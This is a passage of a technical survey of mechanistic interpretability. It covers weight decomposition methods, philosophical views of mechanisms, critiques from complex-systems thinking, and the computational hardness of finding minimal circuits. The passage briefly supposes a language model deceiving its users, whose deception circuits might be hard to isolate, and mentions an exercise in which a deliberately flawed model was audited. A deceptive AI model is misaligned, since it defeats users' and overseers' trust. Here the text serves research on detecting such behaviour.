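The decomposition only partly meets its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much adversarial masks change the model's predictions, using the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find damaging masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and about 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore completely change the output.

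Perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose there are 1,000 circuits that a text doesn't need, and each adds noise of either +0.01 or −0.01. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 0.3, but an adversary can raise the total to about 5 by switching off every circuit with negative noise. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

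VPD also assumes that the network is modular, using different parts on different inputs. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter objected that the most important circuits may be active on a large share of tokens. If a model were trying to deceive its users, for example, the circuits behind the deception might be active most of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find pieces that are needed on nearly every token, such as the pair for attention to recent tokens. But it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if they were all always active.

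A rank-one piece may also be too small to be a unit. Adding days on the circle of weekdays takes a rotation R in a plane. For any two perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂ in that plane, the rotation is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one that reads v₁ and writes Rv₁, and one that reads v₂ and writes Rv₂. Infinitely many such pairs exist, and none is clearly better than the rest, so the natural unit is the whole rotation. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it because the pieces were usually interpretable by themselves.

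Finally, VPD doesn't yet explain the step that caused the difficulty in modular addition. It divides the weight matrices, but the neurons between two matrices still combine the pieces in non-linear ways. The researchers' diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but not the function that relates them. In the modular addition network, VPD might find the weights that read the sines and cosines, but someone would still have to discover the integral.

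### Tests by other researchers

Christensen and Smith (2025) independently extended VPD's predecessor to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads and found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 Small.

The most critical test comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), who developed a rival method called ASPD in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied both methods to one weight matrix in each of three language models. In an intruder test, they gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In an editing test, they removed the pieces that most affected a chosen SAE latent and measured how well the change was confined to that latent, compared with removing the same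 number of random pieces.

| Model | Intruder test, VPD | Intruder test, ASPD | Editing relative to random, VPD | Editing relative to random, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces scored near chance on interpretability, and edits based on them worked no better than random edits. On their own model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD pieces did about as well as standard transcoder latents in an intruder test once they ignored importance values below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold on the larger models, and the scores stayed near chance.

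The comparison has weaknesses. The people who ran it had their own method to promote, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. The editing test measures success by SAE latents, which may favour ASPD because ASPD trains each piece of the weights together with a feature of the activations. But the intruder test doesn't depend on SAE latents, and VPD did poorly there too. The results count against the researchers' statement that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Shi and colleagues say the largest demonstrations have used about 100 million parameters, and consider both the scalability and the interpretation of the method unsettled.

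Cao and colleagues link activations and weights because they think the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method found pieces of GPT-2 Small that correspond to known steps in indirect object identification. Removing one query piece and one key piece from a head that suppresses the repeated name greatly weakened the head's usual attention pattern. Some pieces were broader than expected, including one that represented "token following a name" where the researchers had looked for "token after John". The earlier question about SAEs also applies to ASPD, because a piece tied to a feature is only as good a candidate for a unit as the feature is.

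Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure that there is one correct set of pieces. When they repeated VPD with different random starting values, the best-matching reading or writing directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard per-layer transcoders. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. They describe parts that meet all four requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note that one must first accept the philosophical claim that networks other than toy models have such mechanisms.

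## Two views that reject a single smallest unit

Two groups of critics doubt that networks have the "ground truth" mechanisms that Bushnaq and colleagues are looking for. Some philosophers of science think that what counts as a part depends on what one wants to explain. Some AI researchers think that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that their behaviour doesn't reduce to parts a person could understand.

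### Parts relative to a question

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most philosophers of biology now accept a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. A part belongs to a mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, so scientists can divide the same object differently to explain different phenomena. A biologist explaining how the heart pumps blood divides it into chambers and valves. Explaining its rhythm requires the pacemaker cells and the fibres that carry their signal across the boundaries between chambers.

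Mechanisms also nest inside one another. An account of a brain circuit may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, but that step has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Povich and Craver argue in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that such levels exist only within a particular mechanism. The levels in a star don't correspond to those in a starfish, so there is no reason to expect everything to divide into the same kinds of parts.

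Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They think researchers who look for a network's "true" features have assumed without argument that there is one right way to divide it. They recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models with different aims. One decomposition might be best for controlling a model's outputs and another for detecting deception. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

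On this view, feature splitting need not be a failure. A small dictionary with one latent for dogs and a large one with a latent for each breed could both be right, just as one map can show countries and another counties. Pluralism is less helpful when SAEs learn different latents only because their random starting values differ. These SAEs have the same purpose and size, so neither can explain the difference.

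Pluralists deny that a network has a unique set of components or that the same kind of component is right everywhere. They can still accept that minimal components exist, but to test whether removing a piece destroys a component's function, one must first specify the function. For example, what counts as minimal in an induction head depends on which part of its behaviour one wants to explain.

### What each unit costs

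If the right unit depends on the question, researchers need to know what each one is good for. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare the options. A *mediator* is anything between a network's input and output that carries a causal influence from one to the other. The usual measure of that influence is the *indirect effect*:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

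Here m measures the output on input x, for example as the probability of the right answer. The mediator z normally has the value z₁, and "do" means the researcher sets it to z₂ instead. If setting a neuron to its average value lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5.

The formula works for any unit, so it doesn't settle which one to use. The main differences are in how hard the units are to find and to interpret:

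| Unit | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few, so even slow methods are affordable | It carries many features, and changing it has side effects |
| Neuron | Researchers can test every one | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Group of neurons | It can capture a concept that several neurons encode together | n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, and a group can still mix concepts |
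| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they show how information moves between tokens | It almost always has several functions, and other heads may compensate for its removal |
| Subspace | It can capture a relationship, such as whether two things are equal | Finding it takes labelled data, a specific hypothesis or a lot of computation |
| Direction | It often has one meaning and allows precise control | There are infinitely many, so researchers have to train a separate tool to find the useful ones |
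| Non-linear feature | It can capture structure that directions and flat subspaces miss | Researchers have studied it little |

Just 20 neurons can already form more than a million groups, so researchers often begin with whole layers and move to finer units once they know where to look. Someone who only wants to change a stored fact may not need the finer units.

Mueller and colleagues also warn about compensation. If a researcher removes one head and another takes over its function, the removed head's indirect effect will be small even though the model normally relies on it.

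Hu and colleagues point out that analyses based on different units are compatible because they describe computation at different scales. But comparing how much work each unit takes to study shows only which unit is practical for a researcher. For example, neurons are easy to list, but this isn't evidence that the network's computation divides neatly into neurons.

### Whether any explanation will do

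If parts depend on the question, it might seem that almost any division of a system could count as an explanation. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes this objection to the philosophers' account of mechanisms. The example is a neuron that releases a chemical signal at one end after receiving one at the other. In the textbook explanation, the incoming chemical opens channels in the membrane, charged particles rush in, and a change in voltage travels along the cell until it triggers the release. Franklin-Hall constructs three rivals that also describe organised parts changing in a regular way:

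- One mentions a slight vibration of the membrane that always follows the incoming signal but has no effect on what happens next.
- One cuts the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- One describes the interactions of every atom.

Philosophers of mechanism say that a good explanation must cite causes, natural parts and the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall replies that they haven't explained how to tell which parts are natural or which level is right. The same problem arises for neural networks. Anyone can divide a 40-layer model into four blocks of ten layers and truthfully say that each block changes the activations the next one receives, but this doesn't show that the blocks are natural parts.

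The standards that Williams and colleagues propose give an answer if the question is fixed in advance. The first rival makes a false causal claim, because the neuron would still release its signal if an experimenter could stop the membrane from vibrating. The four-chunk model correctly predicts that cutting the neuron in half will block the signal, so it may be good enough for a surgeon. It is a poor explanation for a pharmacologist, though, because it can't predict the effect of a drug that closes one type of channel. The atomic model could in principle predict both results, but nobody could do the calculation.

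This answer works only if the question is specific. A researcher who says that 200 neurons "explain" subject-verb agreement has to specify which sentences this covers and what happens to the other neurons. Otherwise, the researcher can choose the question afterwards to suit the result.

Pluralism also requires explanations to be consistent about what causes what. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong. Pluralists can accept several compatible explanations without evidence that singles one out. On the opposing *realist* view, a network implements one particular algorithm, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a realist who wants to recover this algorithm needs such evidence.

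### The complex-systems critique

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. They think that the search for understandable mechanisms in large networks will probably fail. Their argument has five steps:

1. A large network has a huge number of components with many weak, non-linear connections. Such systems have *emergent* properties, which appear only above a certain level of complexity.
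2. Scientists rarely understand systems like this by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules.
3. People can't fully explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. It is therefore ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network of similar complexity.
4. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily grasp is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much smaller model could probably do the same work.
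5. A short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

They also cite the field's record. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when layers of the network were set to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

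The first two steps are a good argument against starting with neurons but a weak one against parts in general. Meteorologists, for example, divide the atmosphere into fronts and pressure systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which studies and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons. These patterns are also components in the sense used here. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, even count this approach as mechanistic interpretability.

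An emergent ability can still be explained in terms of parts. Povich and Craver give the example of two stacked toothpicks that can catapult a raisin, which neither could do alone. The toothpicks and their arrangement explain this ability completely.

### How short an explanation can be

The argument about size is harder to answer, because a terabyte is a billion times as large as a kilobyte. But a short explanation of how something works doesn't always make it possible to build a smaller version. The phrase "names in alphabetical order, each followed by a number" explains how a telephone directory works, but nobody could compress the directory into that phrase. A language model also stores many facts, so its mechanisms could be much simpler than its size suggests. The worry about unusual cases remains, since a person looking for one dangerous entry would still have to search the directory.

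It also matters whether one wants to explain a whole model or a single behaviour. Kästner and Crook cite the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which involve more than 50,000 parameters. Researchers could describe the detectors' algorithm in a few English sentences, partly because the same pattern of weights recurs for curves at different angles.

If one behaviour has a short explanation, it follows at most that a small network could produce that behaviour, and sometimes one can. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, started with a network of 2,400 hidden neurons that recognised all ten handwritten digits. With some retraining, they could remove all but a couple of dozen neurons and still get 97% accuracy on the even digits. The argument about size therefore rules out explaining everything a large model does in one paragraph, but not in many paragraphs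 that each explain one thing.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this kind of gradual progress. He bets that within five to ten years researchers will have an "MRI for AI" that reliably diagnoses problems in advanced models. As evidence, he cites the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and a circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

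Researchers are also far from explaining a whole model, by Amodei's own estimates. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of the total. Reading a billion labels at one per second, without stopping, would take a person almost 32 years. AI systems can write and search the labels, but the person would then be relying on a summary.

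Hendrycks and Hiscott use Amodei's MRI comparison to argue against him. A scan can show which areas of a brain are active during a task, but it can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. They conclude that a useful "MRI for AI" would be a top-down tool, and that safety research can progress without a full account of the mechanisms.

### Computational irreducibility

A related argument uses a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. Planetary orbits are reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without calculating its position on every day in between. Some critics of interpretability expect advanced AI systems to be irreducible when they interact with a complicated environment. If they are right, nobody could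 use a system's internal data to predict its behaviour more efficiently than by running it.

Even if this is right, the system could still have understandable parts. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Whether a cell is alive at the next step depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. These rules are simple, but a large enough pattern can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what every pattern will eventually do.

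Interpretability researchers also rarely need to predict everything. A programmer can often show that a program never deletes a file, even without working out what else the program will do. Researchers can also make coarse predictions, just as physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following each molecule. The argument is strongest for detailed predictions of what an AI agent will do over a long period in an open environment. It is much weaker for a single pass through a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers.

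### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect complex systems to have separable parts. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its components are much stronger than the interactions between them. One example is an office building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. The temperature evens out quickly inside a room but slowly between rooms, so over short periods one can study each room by itself.

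Povich and Craver retell Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Tempus assembles each watch in one go and must start again after every interruption. Hora first builds small stable units and then combines them, so an interruption loses only the unit in progress. If a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). If Hora works with units of ten parts, about 90% of attempts at a unit succeed. Simon concluded that evolved systems are likely to be nearly decomposable, since systems with stable parts are easier to build and less vulnerable to damage.

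This may not apply to neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, and pausing it doesn't undo its progress. Povich and Craver also concede that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no intermediate levels.

An experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests a different reason why networks might learn in Hora's way. They trained small networks to decide whether a set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks each used their own 4 bits, and a composite task used all 16. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task. Without them, none of 40 did, even with 2 billion examples. The successful networks may have first learned the four simple answers and then combined them, instead of solving the 16-bit problem directly.

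Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived. Kästner and Crook think decomposability comes in degrees and has to be determined by experiment for each kind of network. They think modern networks are decomposable enough to make the effort worthwhile. Their main example, however, is InceptionV1, which is tiny compared with current language models.

### Whether skills have a location

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), an earlier paper Michaud worked on, proposes that many prediction problems involve a list of indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, and that a model's performance depends on which of them it has learned. A network could still learn separate skills without storing them in separate places.

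The hypothesis offers an explanation of why language models improve smoothly as they grow. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number, and that each missing skill adds the same loss whenever it is needed. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has a remaining loss of roughly

Σ k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

up to a constant factor, where the sum runs over all k greater than n. If α is 1, learning twice as many skills halves the remaining loss. Each skill arrives in a jump, but there are so many that the average looks smooth.

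The evidence for this is mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares the hypothesis, reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training. A smooth loss curve is also compatible with gradual learning. Separating the examples into groups gives better evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found sudden improvements on particular groups that did not show up in the average loss.

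Even so, a quantum is a unit of skill, and the hypothesis doesn't require it to occupy its own part of the network. In their later work, Michaud and colleagues tested whether skills are separated this way, using networks that had learned two unrelated families of bit-counting tasks. They removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore one family's composite task with a little retraining. Often they could also partly restore the other family's composite task, so the two skills must have shared neurons. The overlap varied between training runs, and in some networks the skills were separate enough for one to survive without the other.

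They then continued training on one composite task with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero together. Afterwards, they could remove more neurons without losing that task, and they could no longer restore the other one. Training can therefore localise a skill that wasn't localised before, so a researcher who finds a localised skill in such a network learns little about where that skill was in the original network.

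The same researchers also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to a specialist in Python code. They compared removing the components that seemed least important for Python with removing components at random. After moderate retraining, the two methods worked equally well. The model apparently had no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their method could identify.

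This is good evidence against a simple map from skills to neurons, but it has limits. Predicting Python code is a broad task that probably draws on much of what the model knows. The importance scores were estimates that only moderately matched the effects of removing components, and retraining may have rebuilt some of what was lost. The experiment also didn't test directions or subspaces, and Michaud and colleagues believe that networks compute sparse features that are each spread over many neurons.

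The two views leave open why general models are so capable. If a model's abilities come from a large collection of task-specific circuits, researchers should be able to transfer the relevant ones to a smaller model. If they come from a single algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow model as good as a general one, and each skill may not have a separate mechanism.

### A test on a microprocessor

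When researchers fail to find separate parts in a network, the network may have none, or the researchers' methods may be inadequate. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the results were right.

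"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a chip's behaviours. In one test, the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors turned out to be essential for only one game. But each transistor helps with a basic operation, such as adding binary numbers, that any program might use, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods found transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of the screen, and patterns that matched the chip's clock, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

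The study is strong evidence that the methods can miss real structure, since they failed to find a clear hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger units such as adders. Weak methods could therefore also explain the poor record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, even if networks do have understandable parts. Positive results need equal caution, because the tests also produced convincing parts that weren't there. They correctly showed that Donkey Kong needed a particular transistor, but any other game that needed the same operation would disprove the claim that the transistor was specifically for Donkey Kong.

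The chip shows only that a system can have well-defined parts and still look baffling from the outside. Its designers built it from those parts, whereas nobody designed the internal organisation of a trained network. The study also weakens one of Kästner and Crook's reasons for expecting networks to be easier to understand than brains, which is that researchers can see every weight and run any experiment they like. Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their chip, and the standard methods still failed.

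## Whether a minimal component always exists and can be found

Jonas and Kording's chip had well-defined parts, but standard methods failed to find them. Whether a neural network has minimal parts is likewise a separate question from whether anyone can find them. It takes only a few lines to prove that minimal parts always exist in a weak sense, but finding them is much harder.

### The existence argument

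A researcher first chooses a list of possible parts (such as all the neurons), a behaviour to explain, the inputs to test, the values that replace the activity of removed parts, and a tolerance for error. A set of these parts is *faithful* if removing all the other parts changes the behaviour by no more than the tolerance.

1. The whole network is faithful to itself.
2. If a faithful set contains a smaller faithful set, switch to the smaller one.
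3. Each switch drops at least one part. The list is finite, so the switching has to stop.
4. It stops at a faithful set that contains no smaller faithful set.

The argument also works for subspaces. A space contains infinitely many of them, but each switch to a smaller one lowers the dimension by at least one.

The argument applies whatever the network has learned, so its conclusion reveals little about the network. The minimal set may be large. For example, if a network adds 1,000 numbers using one neuron for each, removing any group of neurons gives the wrong total for some inputs, so the only faithful set is all 1,000. A network can also have several minimal sets, and people may not understand any of them, since the parts on the list could be single weights. The argument also doesn't show that each part is indivisible. If the parts are whole layers, a minimal set of layers may contain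 many separate mechanisms.

The minimal set can even be empty. If a network answers "yes" to every test input, and still does so after a researcher replaces all its activations with their averages, then no parts are needed to reproduce the behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One search removed every neuron, and they excluded its result. The faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement avoids this problem by giving the fully ablated model a score of zero.

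### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal set and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.
- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two identical parts therefore cancel, and the output always equals x₂. A removed part counts as 0.

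| Kind of faithful set | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks the behaviour | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the behaviour | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks the behaviour | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful set in the network has fewer parts | v₁ |

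The set of all six parts is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v₁ is essential but v₆ is not. Hadad and colleagues give the first five parts as their example of a quasi-minimal set, but removing any one of those breaks the output, so that set is also locally minimal.

The existence argument guarantees a subset-minimal set. A cardinally minimal set also exists, since some faithful set must have the fewest parts. The usual definition of a minimal component, that removing any piece destroys its function, is ambiguous. It means local minimality if a "piece" is always a single part, but subset-minimality if a piece can be a group of parts.

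A subset-minimal set may not be unique. The toy network has five: v₁ alone, and four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The set containing only v₁ shares nothing with the pairs. Some small trained networks also have several valid explanations.

### Copies and cancelling pairs

Ablating parts one at a time can give misleading results in two opposite ways.

Suppose neurons a and b both copy a signal that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Each neuron is sufficient by itself, so {a} and {b} are both cardinally minimal. But removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so both get an importance score of zero. A researcher who discards everything with a score of zero removes both, and the behaviour disappears. Testing b again after removing a is safer. This leaves one neuron, but which one depends on the order of the tests. In real models the problem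 can be harder to spot, because other components may compensate for a removed one.

The opposite problem arises when two parts cancel. Hadad and colleagues use a network with three neurons whose output for an input x between 0 and 1 is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x

| Neurons removed | Output | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | Yes |
| First | 0 | No |
| Second | 2x | No |
| Third | 0 | No |
| First and second | x | Yes |

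Every neuron looks essential, so a search that removes one at a time stops immediately. The full set is locally minimal, even though the third neuron is enough by itself. The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. With 500 cancelling pairs, the search keeps all 1,001 neurons when one is enough.

The search gets stuck because adding a part to a faithful set can make it unfaithful. The third neuron, for example, is faithful alone but not together with the first. A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if every set containing a faithful set is also faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, one pass through the parts is enough to find a subset-minimal set. Suppose the final set contained a smaller faithful set. The search must then have kept some part c that the smaller set lacks, because removing c broke the behaviour. But the parts that remained without c included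 the whole smaller set, so under a monotonic test they would have been faithful, and the search would have removed c.

Bushnaq and colleagues' method for decomposing weights has a similar requirement, under which two parts whose effects cancel each other both count as needed. Whether such a pair belongs to the minimal mechanism therefore depends on the definition a researcher uses.

### How hard the search is

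A network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets of parts, too many to check in a network of realistic size. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better method could always avoid this exponential growth. They studied multilayer perceptrons, stacks of neuron layers without attention, and treated each neuron as a part. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also matter for finding circuits of neurons in language models.

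Researchers in this field call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The table gives the main results. All but the first concern a network's behaviour on a single input.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another | Efficient method exists |
| Find a quasi-minimal set | Efficient method exists |
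| Find a subset-minimal set of any size | Unknown |
| Find a faithful set of at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Count the subset-minimal sets | #P-complete, which is at least as hard |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. Adolfi and colleagues show that circuit discovery is this hard by converting a known NP-complete problem, *clique*, into it. Clique is like looking for k people in a social network who all know one another. An efficient method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques efficiently.

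The first row of the table may help explain why researchers have found so many selective neurons. It is easy to find a neuron that responds to dogs, but much harder to find the smallest set of neurons that lets the network recognise dogs.

The third row concerns the sets that the existence argument guarantees. Nobody knows whether an efficient method can always find such a set, even when any size is acceptable.

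Explaining the behaviour on all possible inputs is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it could fail on any one of them. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice, but under standard assumptions they can't do this efficiently for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other inputs.

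The search can be hard even when the circuit is small. Finding 10 neurons among 1,000 by brute force means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and adding an eleventh neuron multiplies that number by 90. Adolfi and colleagues show that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, assuming a further standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1].

They also rule out several kinds of approximation, again under standard assumptions. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. An efficient method also can't find the smallest circuit with high probability, or in all but a few cases. The results still allow an efficient method that guarantees, for example, a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

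A researcher can easily find a quasi-minimal set by putting the parts in any order and using binary search. Removing none of the parts preserves the behaviour and removing all of them breaks it, so at some point in the order, removing one more part breaks the behaviour. Testing the halfway point shows which half contains such a point, and repeating this narrows it down to a single part. This takes about 18 tests for the 239,616 neurons of Gemma-2-2B, while removing parts one at a time until every remaining part is essential could take up to 29 billion. But binary search identifies only one essential part, and the rest of the set may be superfluous.

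Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods for automated circuit discovery, which remove components one at a time when removing them has little effect, are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. They think this explains why some circuits contain unnecessary parts.

These are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. For example, if a network has many redundant circuits for a behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but there are also more rival explanations. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental record so far is evidence against such optimism. Their proofs can't settle whether the search is easier in trained networks, because nobody knows how closely those networks resemble the hard cases.

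### Circuits with proofs

Researchers can get much stronger guarantees than usual when the network is small. Most methods test a circuit on sample inputs, so it might fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues instead use a *verifier*, a program that proves limits on a network's output for every input in a region. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their search removes a part only if this proof succeeds.

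They tested four small vision networks. One classifies digits, one traffic signs and one everyday objects, and the fourth, TaxiNet, processes runway images to help steer a taxiing aircraft. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images and on every image that differed from one of them by at most a small amount per pixel. The table compares average circuit sizes with those from the same search without proofs. "Robust" means the circuit stayed within the tolerance on all of these images.

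| Network | Parts in total | Size without proofs | Robust without proofs | Size with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

(One of the paper's tables gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

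All the circuits with proofs are robust by construction and only slightly larger, but they take much longer to find. The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit, while the search with proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes.

The size of a minimal circuit depends heavily on how much the researchers let the input and output vary. When they allowed each pixel in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.005, the average circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. Raising the allowed error from 0.5 to 3 shrank the average from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. A network therefore has no minimal circuit for "recognising a 7" until someone specifies the images and the acceptable error. These circuits also cover only three images and their close neighbours, rather than a whole class.

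Hadad and colleagues need a monotonic test to prove that a circuit is minimal, because a proof that it is faithful isn't enough. They show that a test is monotonic if it also varies the activity of the removed parts over a wide enough region, and if any mixture of activations taken from different inputs could also be produced by some single input. The second condition is very demanding. The first layer's activity determines the second layer's, so no input can produce the first layer's response to one image together with a different response in the second layer. Strictly, an ordinary network with several layers meets the condition only if its later layers are constant over the region.

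If the test is monotonic, researchers can also find the smallest faithful circuit by using *blocking sets*, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. In the example with two copies, {a, b} is a blocking set, so every faithful circuit contains a or b. The smallest set that includes a part from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. If researchers know only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

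Hadad and colleagues tried this on the digit network, which has 6,579 candidate blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from the simpler search matched the lower limit in size, and none was smaller. This suggests the simpler search can find the smallest circuits in this network, even though the theorem's condition doesn't strictly hold. The blocking-set method would be infeasible for Gemma-2-2B, whose neurons form more than 2 quadrillion groups of three.

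*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee that works for larger models, including GPT-2. It repeats an existing search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset to find a circuit that provably stays the same under limited changes to the data. Its language circuits were up to 80% smaller than those of other methods, with equal or better accuracy. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily minimal. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that methods that prove faithfulness certify a circuit's behaviour but don't show that it is the only correct circuit. As a standard for the correct circuit, it prefers a set of artificial models that researchers built with known circuits.

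### Minimality as a short description

Counting parts is a crude measure of simplicity, since one complicated part may be harder to understand than ten simple ones. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring the length of the whole explanation in bits:

description length = wiring + parts + interpretation

The first term is the length of the description of how the parts connect, the second is the length of the description of what each part computes, and the third is the length of the translation of the parts into concepts that a person understands. An explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each part approximately, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would count as a very short description of anything.

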